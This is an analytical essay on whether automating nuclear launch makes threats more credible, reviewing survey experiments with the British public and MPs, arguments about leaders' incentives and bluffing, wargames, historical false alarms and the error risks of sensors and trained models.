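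If the figure does come from the second survey, the softer wording did not reduce the effect on belief, although the researchers had expected it to. The doubt about the human-controlled sentence would then matter much less. But a belief effect of about the same size would have come with a weaker and less certain effect on willingness to yield, which is another sign that the two are only weakly related.

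### What 117 MPs said

In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the softer wording of the scenario to 117 MPs, a little under a fifth of the House of Commons. About 67 percent were Labour and 18 percent Conservative, close to the parties' shares of the House.

There were too few MPs to split into two groups and detect anything but a very large effect, so Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both forms of the explicit threat, in random order, after the vague warning. This design compares each MP's responses with one another, so differences between hawks and doves don't affect the result. Earlier research they cite found that such designs can cut the margin of error by 20 to 58 percent.

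The 2025 draft gives these averages:

| | Vague warning | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat | Reported effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

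The reported effects differ slightly from the gaps between the averages, perhaps because some MPs skipped a question.

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated than when he kept control. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about .02, so if automation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about one in fifty such surveys. The draft gave a p-value of about .01.

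A net ten or eleven of the 117 MPs (nine percent) stopped supporting intervention because of the machine, so a handful of different answers would have changed the result noticeably. The researchers also asked three questions about each explicit threat, and each extra question increased the chance of a false positive. A strict correction for three questions would lower the usual significance threshold from .05 to about .017, which this result would narrowly miss. The researchers had predicted the effect in advance, which makes it more credible, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

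The size of the effect also depends on how support is measured. The nine-point figure comes from dividing the answers into support and everything else. By that measure, support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the vague warning. Automation accounts for about nine of those points, and making the threat explicit accounts for only about four. On the full seven-point scale, making the threat explicit had the larger effect, moving MPs by 0.39 of a point, while automating it moved them by a further 0.18. Probably a fair number of MPs became less enthusiastic but still supportive when Putin first mentioned nuclear weapons, and a few of them stopped supporting intervention when he automated the threat.

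Even then, most of the House did not turn against defending Estonia. Higher scores meant more opposition, and if the scale ran from 1 to 7, as such scales usually do, the average of 3.0 after the automated threat still leaned towards crossing the line. Weeks after the survey, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz thought their findings contradicted him. That seems too strong, since MPs' support weakened somewhat but on average they still favoured a step far riskier than supporting Ukraine.

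The bottom row of the table partly explains why MPs would support intervention despite seeing a 39 percent chance that it would lead to a nuclear attack. They also saw a 28 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO held back, so staying out would have reduced the risk by only about 11 points. Taken literally, their answers make intervention reasonable for anyone who thinks abandoning Estonia would be more than about a ninth as bad as a Russian nuclear strike.

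### Why did MPs back down without believing the threat more?

Automation barely changed the MPs' estimate of how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons. The small sample is not a good explanation, because the same MPs raised their estimate by a statistically significant 3.6 points when the threat went from vague to explicit. An effect as large as the 12 points seen among the public would have been hard to miss.

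The design may partly explain this, since an MP who has just written down 40 percent for one threat may feel some pressure to repeat the number for a similar-looking one. But the MPs were under the same pressure when they answered the question about intervention, and those answers did change.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public and have more faith in it, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. If knowledge weakened the effect of automation, citizens who know more about international relations should have reacted less to it, but the researchers found no consistent pattern of that kind in their public surveys. This is only a rough check, and it relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which are a poor guide to what they know.

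They also suggest that MPs may trust a government to test such a system before using it, which would explain why automation did not increase their fear of accidents. But MPs put the chance of a mistaken launch at 28 percent, which suggests they had little faith in Russian testing. A simpler explanation is that MPs already thought a nuclear crisis with Russia was so prone to error that a computer could not make it much worse.

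Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs became more reluctant to intervene. One is uncertainty. An MP might give 39 percent as a best guess for both threats but feel much less sure of it for the machine, which is new and can't be reasoned with. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the loss from being wrong is infinite.

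The comparison with Pascal doesn't work. If the possible loss is so great that any chance of it justifies backing down, an MP should have backed down from the human-controlled threat too, since it carried the same estimated chance of nuclear war. Being less sure of an estimate also doesn't change the expected loss. If an MP thinks the chance is equally likely to be 9 percent or 69 percent, the overall chance is still 39 percent.

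A better version of the argument is that people often dislike not knowing the odds, and will choose a gamble with known odds over an equally good one with unknown odds. MPs who felt this way might back down from the automated threat even though their best guess of the odds had not changed. The researchers could test this by asking people how confident they are in their estimates, or what lowest and highest chances they would consider reasonable. If the explanation is right, the range should be wider for the automated threat, and the MPs whose ranges widened most should be the ones who backed down.

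Their other explanation is that the machine gave MPs a better excuse to offer voters. Horowitz had found in earlier work with Matthew Levendusky that leaders suffer less for backing down when they can point to new information. This would explain why politicians changed their position without changing their beliefs. It explains the public's response less well, because members of the public have no voters to face, yet they also became more reluctant in the first survey for reasons that went beyond belief. A researcher could test the explanation by telling half of the MPs that Putin had made the threat in secret. If MPs were looking for an excuse, a machine that the public knew nothing about should affect their position much less.

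The questions could not have detected another possible explanation. The survey asked for the chance that Russia would use *at least one* nuclear weapon, and an MP might think that chance equal in both cases but expect a worse war if a computer controlled the launch. Putin could fire once and then stop to negotiate, while a computer that reacts to every NATO missile or aircraft might fire again each time the alliance responded. Backing down would then be rational, and the theory would need only a small change. Automation would work by making the threatened punishment seem larger, not more likely. Asking how many weapons Russia would use could settle this.

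Chance is also a possible explanation. Together, the three studies give strong evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat more believable to the British public. The evidence that it makes people yield is weaker. It consists of one clear result among the public, one unclear result, and ten or eleven MPs who moved.

### From a questionnaire to a cabinet

In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to decide whether to believe that. Both forms of the threat had this backing, so it does not make the comparison unfair, but the results only describe cases where the system's existence is not in doubt. An unconfirmed claim would probably have a smaller effect.

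Answering a questionnaire is also different from deciding whether to go to war. In a crisis the prime minister and a few colleagues would hear from military commanders and allied governments, and could ask about options that were not in the survey, such as attacking the launch system or sending Estonia weapons. They would also be frightened, unlike an MP filling in a form. Fear could make them more cautious, or it could make them reluctant to be the government that broke NATO. MPs' answers are a better guide to what these leaders would do than the public's answers are, but most of the 117 MPs would not have taken part in the decision.

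The public surveys matter partly because leaders pay attention to public opinion. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force if the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes similar evidence from an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them. None of these experiments tested whether a frightened public would persuade leaders to abandon an ally.

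It is less clear that politicians react to threats as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and ordinary people, in which over 98 percent of effects had the same direction in both groups and almost 90 percent did not differ in size. The MPs' answers on credibility seem to be an exception. But the MPs saw both explicit threats and the public saw only one, so the difference could come from the method. Showing both threats to members of the public would be a cheap way to test this.

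Britain is also an unusual target because it has its own nuclear weapons, it leads the NATO force in Estonia, and the scenario names it as a place Russia would strike. The researchers thought at first that the scenario was a fairly hard case for an automated threat, since Estonia has a NATO guarantee and Putin had made nuclear threats before without carrying them out. By publication, Schwartz and Horowitz called it neither hard nor easy, because Russia had also built a partly automated system in the past and had shown in Ukraine how much it was willing to suffer.

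People in a country without nuclear weapons might be easier to frighten, but Poles or Estonians might be much harder to frighten because Russia could attack them next. American attitudes would matter more than those in any of these countries, since NATO would depend heavily on American forces to drive Russia out, but the three studies did not include Americans.

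## Would a leader switch such a system on, and would anyone believe it?

In the scenario used in the British surveys, Putin had already switched the system on, and intelligence agencies had confirmed it. A real leader would first have to decide that the possible gain was worth the danger, and then convince his opponents that he had done something most of them would consider reckless. Even if people react to automated threats as the theory predicts, a leader might decide not to switch the system on, or might not be believed if he did.

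### What the leader stands to lose

The target of an automated threat compares the cost of yielding with the risk of a nuclear strike. The leader who makes the threat has a calculation of his own. Suppose he would gain 20 units of value if the target yields and lose 500 in a nuclear war, and that making no threat leaves him where he is. If the target defies him, the machine fires with a probability of 0.9, so defiance costs him 450 on average. If *p* is the chance that the target yields, the threat is worth making only if

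20*p* − 450(1 − *p*) > 0.

This requires *p* to be above about 96 percent. The leader must be almost certain that the target will give in, because he would lose as much from one act of defiance as he would gain from more than twenty successes.

Accidents make the bet worse. If the machine has a 2 percent chance of firing even when the target obeys, the leader's expected loss from accidents is 10, or half the prize, and the required chance that the target yields rises to about 98 percent. At 4 percent, the expected loss cancels the whole prize, so the threat isn't worth making even if the target is sure to yield. A small risk of accidents can therefore decide whether the leader makes the threat, even though it barely changed the target's decision in the earlier example.

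A leader can make an ordinary threat with much less confidence that the target will yield, because he can back down. If he would order a strike only 3 percent of the time when defied, he loses 15 on average each time the target defies him, and the threat is worth making if the target yields at least 43 percent of the time. This ignores the embarrassment of backing down, but that would have to be almost as bad as a nuclear war for an ordinary threat to require as much confidence as an automated one.

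Automation therefore has to do more than make the target somewhat more willing to yield. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects in their surveys "meaningful but modest". A shift in individual opinions is not the same as a change in the chance that a government yields, but those results would still give little reassurance to a leader who needed to be 96 percent sure.

### Why leaders keep a way out

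In his book *Untied Hands*, Reiter argues that leaders rarely accept this kind of bet because tying their hands could force them into what he calls "the wrong war", one they would not want to fight when the time came. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves their later choices open. When they do tie their hands, they do it in narrow circumstances and no more tightly than they think necessary.

In his chapter on automatic commitments, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter (2025) concludes that states are "deeply averse" to letting a computer carry out a commitment to go to war, and that none has done so. He includes the Soviet Union and Perimeter in that conclusion. Much of his evidence comes from crises and alliances since 1945. He finds that every alliance treaty of that period contains wording that lets a member decide whether to fight, and he denies that governments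 station small garrisons abroad to force themselves into a war.

Reiter thinks leaders avoid some of these commitments because they would persuade an adversary only by leaving the leader no way to back out. One can therefore accept Schwartz and Horowitz's theory and still expect no government to act on it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly predicts that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. It argues that the greater danger is AI making people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves.

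The historical record supports Reiter, but it is small. Only a handful of states have had nuclear weapons, and for most of the nuclear era computers could do much less with sensor data than they can now, so some of the restraint may have come from the limits of the technology. Leaders have also given up control of a launch when they feared dying before they could order it, as with American pre-delegation and the Soviet bunker crew. By most accounts a person could still refuse to launch, which fits Reiter's claim that leaders give up as little control as they can. But the examples also show that leaders will give up a great deal of control when they are frightened enough.

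If he is right, a leader who wanted the benefits of an automated threat might build the system, test it and leave it switched off. The expense would show that the leader was serious, and the decision to activate it could wait. A leader who did activate it would probably want an override, for the same reason that governments want loopholes in their treaties, but an override would make the threat much weaker.

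### When giving up control might look worth it

A leader who is already losing would switch the system on at a lower chance that the target yields. Suppose he expects to lose 100 units if he does nothing, perhaps because his army is retreating. With a 2 percent risk of accidents, the required chance falls from about 98 percent to 77 percent. If he expects to lose 300 units, because defeat would probably mean losing his office and perhaps his life, it falls to about 37 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz describe such a leader as needing to "gamble for resurrection". Because doing nothing also leads to disaster, he accepts a bet that a more secure leader would refuse.

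Even a leader with no plans to coerce anyone may want the machine for retaliation if he fears decapitation. Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike forces will largely determine the risks it takes with AI. Automation may increase speed and endurance but reduce reliability. A state that is sure it can retaliate after an attack has little reason to accept less reliability, but one that fears losing its few missiles or its leaders in the first hour may decide that an unreliable system is better than none.

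Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than countries with secure forces. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could come from a belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. The United States, by contrast, chose to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for an aircraft with a nuclear mission. These examples fit the argument but do not test it, and Horowitz says the evidence will come in the years ahead.

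His argument explains defensive automation better than the use of automation for conquest. Russia has a large arsenal that could survive an attack, so fear of decapitation gives it little reason to automate while it holds Estonia. A small nuclear power has more reason to automate but is badly placed to use the system to protect an invasion, because a stronger opponent might try to destroy it before it was ready. One country could still have both motives at different times. A government might build a system for retaliation, find itself losing a conventional war years later, and add a new trigger.

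AI could also weaken the confidence on which Horowitz's argument depends. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow seas, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. A launcher can move before a weapon reaches it, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries and electronics. But a government that feared such a breakthrough might automate its launch system even if none had happened.

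A government may also fear that, if AI speeds up conventional war, it will lose before it has time to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could encourage launch on warning and pre-delegation. But he points out that war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and that even a rapid defeat need not prevent nuclear retaliation. The fear is more serious where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, because an attack on one could disable the other.

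Autocrats have another reason to like machines because they often distrust their own soldiers. To protect themselves from coups, they may promote officers for loyalty instead of ability. Horowitz expects robotic systems to appeal to them because a few loyalists could run large forces from a central command post. He thinks such systems could appeal even more to Leninist governments such as China's.

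This motive is weaker when the decision is whether to launch nuclear weapons. A computer can't join a coup, so a dictator might prefer it to pre-delegating authority to a general. But he would then have to trust the engineers who wrote and maintained the program, and he would give up some of the personal control he feared losing to generals. A system that carried out his own order without needing a crew to cooperate would solve the problem of disloyal officers and leave the decision with him.

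The armed forces may object as well. Horowitz notes that militaries want weapons that work and can be controlled, and that the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. He thinks the most dangerous time is when a military is enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it but researchers have not yet solved its safety problems. A leader at that stage might believe the risk of an accidental launch was 0.2 percent when it was 5 percent. In the example, the leader would think he was risking 1 unit to gain 20 when he was actually risking 25.

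### The teams that chose a dead hand

A series of wargames provides some evidence about how people behave when they doubt their own command system. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on games played by 580 people in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

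The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. A second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them. A third had the weapon and learned that the neighbour had one too, and a control group was in neither position. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, and the players answered surveys about their reasons.

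In the games, no team with a vulnerable command system fired its nuclear weapons early to avoid losing the ability to use them, although this is a common fear. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Among players whose country was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons.

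Many teams nevertheless responded to the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, so that the neighbour would see a first strike as suicidal. Another wanted to protect its command system by bringing it to "an autonomous level". A team in the first scenario authorised lower commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour that it had done so.

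The plan closest to an invader's threat came from a team that was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon. The team would announce that all its nuclear sites, including the submarines, had authority to launch automatically if the neighbour attacked with nuclear weapons or if the team's country lost the war. The second trigger uses the dead hand to prevent a conventional defeat, not to survive a nuclear strike. The team was defending its own territory, but an invader might make the same threat once its invasion began to fail.

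The games support Horowitz's argument, because the researchers varied how much players could trust their command system, and some players who could not trust theirs explicitly chose automation as the remedy. The games do not show how common this choice was, because Schneider and colleagues write of "many teams" without giving a number and group teams that chose a machine with teams that chose an officer. The vulnerability in the games was also probably much worse than a real one would be, since a single cyberattack could disable a nuclear command system only if the system was highly centralised and had few backups.

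The games are weaker evidence against Reiter. A team could automate its arsenal by writing a sentence, nobody had to build the system or live with it afterwards, and the opponent did not respond to the plans. Only 16 percent of the players said they had nuclear expertise, though more than half were senior professionals in their own fields. Real cabinets would have months or years to hear objections while engineers built the system. Colleagues could restrain a reckless leader even in a three-hour game, where one player who had pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached".

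### Why the target may suspect a bluff

Several teams planned to tell the neighbour about their automated launch systems. Coercion requires this, because a secret system can still retaliate after its owner is dead but can't persuade anyone to yield. Proving that a launch system is automated is much harder than announcing it, because the missiles, radars and command posts may look the same whether a person or a program makes the final decision.

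A government could in theory show its opponents the software, but Schwartz and Horowitz think this is highly unlikely because an enemy might find a weakness in the source code. Even if a state took that risk, it would be hard to prove that its missiles ran that code, or would still run it the next day. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that uncertainty about whether a system is on could make the threat less effective, citing Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on autonomous weapons and deterrence.

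The leader also has a strong reason to lie. If he only pretends to have switched the system on, he gets the same concession when the target yields, and can still back down when it doesn't. In the example, a bluff is worth trying if it works 43 percent of the time, while a real system with a 2 percent accident risk has to work 98 percent of the time. Even a desperate leader has reason to bluff. If he expects to lose 300 by doing nothing, and a bluff would work one time in five, the real system would have to work almost half the time to be the better choice. Switching it on makes sense only if the target can tell it from a bluff, and the leader will struggle to prove that it is real.

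A target that understands this should assume that most claims of automation are false. It might still make a minor concession in response to a doubtful claim, as in the earlier example, but probably not a large one.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out, however, that a claim to have activated such a system may be less believable when the stakes are low, because few leaders would run such a risk for a small prize. This weakens the threat even though the target would need less evidence to give way to a small demand. If the leader wants something valuable enough to explain the risk, the target will need more evidence before it gives way.

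The MPs' answers provide little evidence about whether automation is hard to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it may be, because the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. But an MP who accepted the survey's story had no reason to suspect a bluff about the machine, so the result must have some other explanation.

### Ways to make the claim believable

A leader could demonstrate the system by letting observers watch a sensor signal launch an unarmed missile. This would be good evidence that the equipment worked, but it would not show that the system was on during a later crisis or that it would respond to the announced trigger. Observers might also fail to understand the test, as American intelligence apparently did when the Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984. A more open test would be easier to understand, but it could reveal which sensors and radio links to attack.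 A test during a crisis might itself look like the start of an attack, so a leader would do better to hold it in peacetime.

Public statements put the leader's reputation at risk, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that this matters to some extent even in autocracies. They also suggest in their later article that honest claims about automation could make future claims more credible, while a leader caught lying would lose credibility. The loss seems more likely than the gain, because a leader would have few chances to build a reputation for honesty. A target that yields may never learn whether the machine was real, and one that defies a real machine will probably find out in a nuclear war. But a liar could protect himself after a failed bluff by saying that the target had not quite met the conditions for launch, or that he had used the override out of mercy.

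Private messages can also add credibility, according to research that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. They would let the target's leaders give way without public humiliation. But fewer people would know if the threat was empty, so the leader making it would risk less by lying. Secrecy would also leave the target's politicians without an excuse to give voters for backing down.

Intelligence, such as the human sources and electronic intercepts that Schwartz and Horowitz mention, could be more persuasive than anything the leader says, because the target would think it had learned something he meant to hide. But a leader can have his officers discuss an imaginary system on a line he expects foreign agencies to tap. Even honest sources may be wrong or disagree, as Soviet officers and engineers did about Perimeter's automatic trigger. A foreign agency might have only a few days to settle such a question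 during an invasion.

The leader's circumstances are harder to fake. Advances in AI have made it easier to believe that a state could automate a launch, so the remaining doubt is mostly about whether its leader would. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more credible from an autocrat known to distrust his military, or from a leader losing a war. The target can consider what the leader stands to gain or lose. If the leader has just taken Tallinn easily and could withdraw without much harm, he would need to be almost certain of success before switching on a real machine, so a bluff is much more likely. If his army is collapsing and his life may depend on the outcome, the target has better reason to take him seriously. Bluffing would still be less risky for him, but the target could no longer assume that no sensible leader would switch on a real machine.

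A leader might also hint at an automated system without offering proof. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this option to the American policy on Taiwan, under which Washington leaves its response to an attack uncertain. The hints would create some fear with less damage to his reputation, and he could retreat from them more easily. This may suit a leader who wants to make an alliance hesitate, because the most nervous member could take the hints seriously even if the others did not.

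The leader could be vague about whether the machine was on, but he would have to be clear about what would set it off. Allied governments that did not know whether reconnaissance flights or arms deliveries counted as intervention could do something he had forbidden without meaning to. If the machine was real, he would then have started a nuclear war with opponents who had been trying to obey him.

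## How could an automated system launch when nobody intended it?

Stating the trigger precisely can help opponents avoid crossing it by accident, but it can't prevent the system from reacting to a false alarm. Since 1960, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems have mistaken harmless events for missile attacks, and computers have reported missiles when nothing was there. In the best-known cases, somebody doubted the report and had time to look for other evidence. An automated launch system removes that person from the decision. If it is meant for coercion, it also has to react to events far more common than nuclear attacks.

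### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large attack on North America. The radar, which technicians were still bringing into full service, had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. Its designers had not allowed for such echoes. At NORAD, the Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack unlikely.

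On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning computer, and screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

The following June, a faulty chip in a communications computer put stray digits into messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers kept changing randomly. The sensors had again detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

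On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. A rare alignment of the satellites' orbits with sunlight on high clouds had caused a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, thought that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had been unreliable. Ground radar had detected nothing, but it couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon, so this proved little in the first few minutes.

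On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

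Perimeter, as most Soviet officers described it, would not have fired in any of these cases, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. A system that launched on warning might have fired in several of them. Its designers could have prevented some of these errors with simple rules, such as ignoring warnings of fewer than fifty missiles, but they probably would not have thought to include a rule that took Khrushchev's location into account.

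In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked properly, but the computers that passed their data to people introduced errors. More sensors would not have helped a launch program that took its data from those computers. The officers avoided being misled by checking directly with the sensor stations.

These cases give some support to the people in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys who feared an accident more when a computer controlled the launch. They don't show how close the world came to nuclear war, since several more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a missile.

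### Why most alarms can be false even when the sensor is good

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks. On a day without an attack, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or about one every 27 years.

Even if a sensor is rarely wrong, most of its alarms can be false when attacks are much rarer than its errors. Suppose there were about 100 attacks over ten million days, and the sensor detected 99 of them but also raised about 1,000 false alarms. If an automated system launched at every alarm, about 91 percent of its launches would be mistaken.

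The usual remedy is the American rule that two independent sensor systems must agree. Depp and Scharre call this "dual phenomenology" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, the chance that both raise a false alarm on the same day is 1 in 100 million, and only about one joint alarm in a thousand would be false.

But the errors may be related, as with Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms. A software update might affect both sensors, or both might feed the same faulty computer. Suppose 1 percent of one sensor's false alarms have a cause that also produces a false alarm in the other. The chance of a false joint alarm is then about 1 in a million each day, a hundred times the chance with unrelated errors, and about 9 percent of joint alarms are false.

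| Condition for launch | Share of alarms that are false | Average time between false alarms | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 91% | 27 years | 1% |
| Two sensors agree, with unrelated errors | 0.1% | 270,000 years | 2% |
| Two sensors agree, and 1% of false alarms share a cause | 9% | 2,700 years | 2% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack. But they show that the benefit of a second sensor depends mostly on how often both sensors fail together. That rate is hard to measure, because engineers may never have seen both fail at once.

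A crisis makes an attack more likely, which makes an alarm more credible, but it also brings more military flights, jamming and hurried changes to equipment, which can cause false alarms. If the daily chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 and the sensor works as well as before, about 91 percent of a single sensor's alarms are real. If false alarms also become a hundred times as common, about 91 percent of its alarms are false. A leader would switch on a coercive system in such a crisis, when its past performance in peacetime is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

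### Why aircraft are a worse trigger than explosions

Perimeter could act only after it had detected a combination of signs that hardly anything but a nuclear explosion produces and had lost contact with the General Staff. The automated system in the British surveys has neither safeguard. It reacts to missile launches and strike aircraft while the Russian leadership is alive and able to give orders.

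Strike aircraft fly every day, and the same type may patrol, train or drop bombs. Radar can show an aircraft's position and speed, but not the pilot's orders. In the early 1980s, American bombers sometimes flew straight towards Soviet airspace several times a week and turned away at the last moment, partly to test Soviet radar. An automated system that treated approaching bombers as an attack could have started a nuclear war in response to one of these flights.

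People have misidentified aircraft that were much closer. On 1 September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the Iraq war. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the Patriot accidents partly on the automated systems that tracked and identified aircraft, and partly on an established habit of relying on the automatic settings. (This is Lauren Kahn, who studies military AI, not Herman Kahn of the Doomsday Machine.)

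Even a very low error rate is dangerous if there are enough flights. Suppose 100 NATO combat aircraft fly near Estonia each day of a standoff, and the system mistakes one harmless flight in 100,000 for an attack. The chance of a mistaken launch is about 1 in 1,000 each day and nearly 7 percent over ten weeks. In the earlier example of a leader with 20 units to gain and 500 to lose, a 4 percent risk of an accident was enough to offset the whole gain.

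A second sensor does little to prevent this kind of error. It is a good defence against false detections, such as the five missiles that Oko reported. But a satellite and a radar can both correctly detect an aircraft, and the system can still misjudge what the aircraft is doing. The rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was also real, but the radar crew had not received Norway's notice of the launch.

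The invader could program the system to wait for stronger evidence, such as explosions among its troops. But Estonian forces would be causing many such explosions, possibly with weapons from NATO countries, so the system would have to determine whether a NATO aircraft had dropped a particular bomb.

Unlike a government that wants to launch before incoming warheads land, an invader could build in an hour's delay, because a NATO air strike in Estonia would not usually threaten the invader's nuclear missiles. Officers could use the hour to check a doubtful report, but only if they had the power to cancel the launch, and that power would make the threat less believable.

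### What a trained model could get wrong

A trained model might distinguish a bomber from an airliner better than fixed rules would. But developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and Horowitz warns that algorithms can fail unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover.

The 1983 false alarm, for example, came from an alignment of clouds, sunlight and orbits that a simulation would have included only if somebody had thought of it. A model trained without it would still have had to classify the reading, and might not have labelled it "unknown". Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by checking Oko's readings against a satellite in a different kind of orbit, but they could do so only because Petrov had not treated the first failure as a real attack.

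A model may also report how confident it is, and that number is easy to misread. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days, so that it has enough examples of each. If the model then gives a reading a 99 percent chance of being an attack, and its scores are accurate for the training data, that reading is 99 times as likely to occur in an attack as on an ordinary day. But if the real chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100,000, the chance after this reading is only about 1 in 1,000. A launch program that treated the score as the probability of an attack would overestimate that probability about a thousandfold. Developers know how to correct for this, but the correction requires a good estimate of how likely an attack is, which nobody has.

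Errors in a trained model are also hard to trace. Engineers eventually traced the 1980 fault to a chip they could replace, but an error in a large model usually doesn't come from a single parameter. Developers can retrain the model with the troublesome case included, but this may change how it responds to other cases, so they have to repeat their tests.

Enemies can cause errors deliberately. Horowitz lists three ways: *spoofing* a system by feeding it false signals, hacking into it, and "poisoning" its training data with misleading examples. The target of a coercive threat would have little reason to make the system fire, since it would be the one attacked. A third country or a terrorist group that wanted a war might, but it would probably find a well-guarded military system very hard to enter.

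An attempt to disable the system may be a greater danger. Before sending aircraft to Estonia, NATO would want to blind the Russian sensors or cut the links to the missiles. If the program treated lost contact as a sign of attack, jamming or a power failure could set it off. But NATO could defeat the threat by jamming the system if the program did nothing when contact was lost. A designer who cared most about credibility would be tempted to make the program treat lost contact as an attack, and might even announce this to discourage tampering.

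### How one false alarm could cause another

In 1979, American fighters and the president's command plane took off because of a false warning of a Soviet attack. Soviet sensors could have detected those aircraft. If a Soviet program had treated the takeoffs as preparation for a strike and raised the alert level of Soviet missiles, American satellites might have detected activity at the missile bases. That activity would have seemed to confirm the original alarm.

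In such a loop, every sensor could be working correctly after the first mistake. Each side would gain more evidence of the other's hostility, but all of it would result from that mistake. Checking with another sensor would make things worse, because that sensor would have something real to detect.

People can interrupt this process by calling the radar station or the other government. The American officers needed about six minutes in 1979, and automated systems on both sides could exchange several rounds of responses in that time. No such loop has occurred between nuclear forces, and it would lead to a launch only if at least one side's system were set to launch in response to the other's preparations. But a government that feared losing its missiles on the ground might set its system that way.

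Speed also affects the people who remain involved in the decision. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgements and slow, deliberate ones. Leaders are more likely to rely on the quick kind when weapons and computers leave them less time. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was simple, but he still needed time for it.

### Would an officer overrule the machine?

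An officer who can veto a launch can prevent a mistaken one only if he is willing to disbelieve the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. It can make a person miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, or act on a bad recommendation. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Some followed the aid even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

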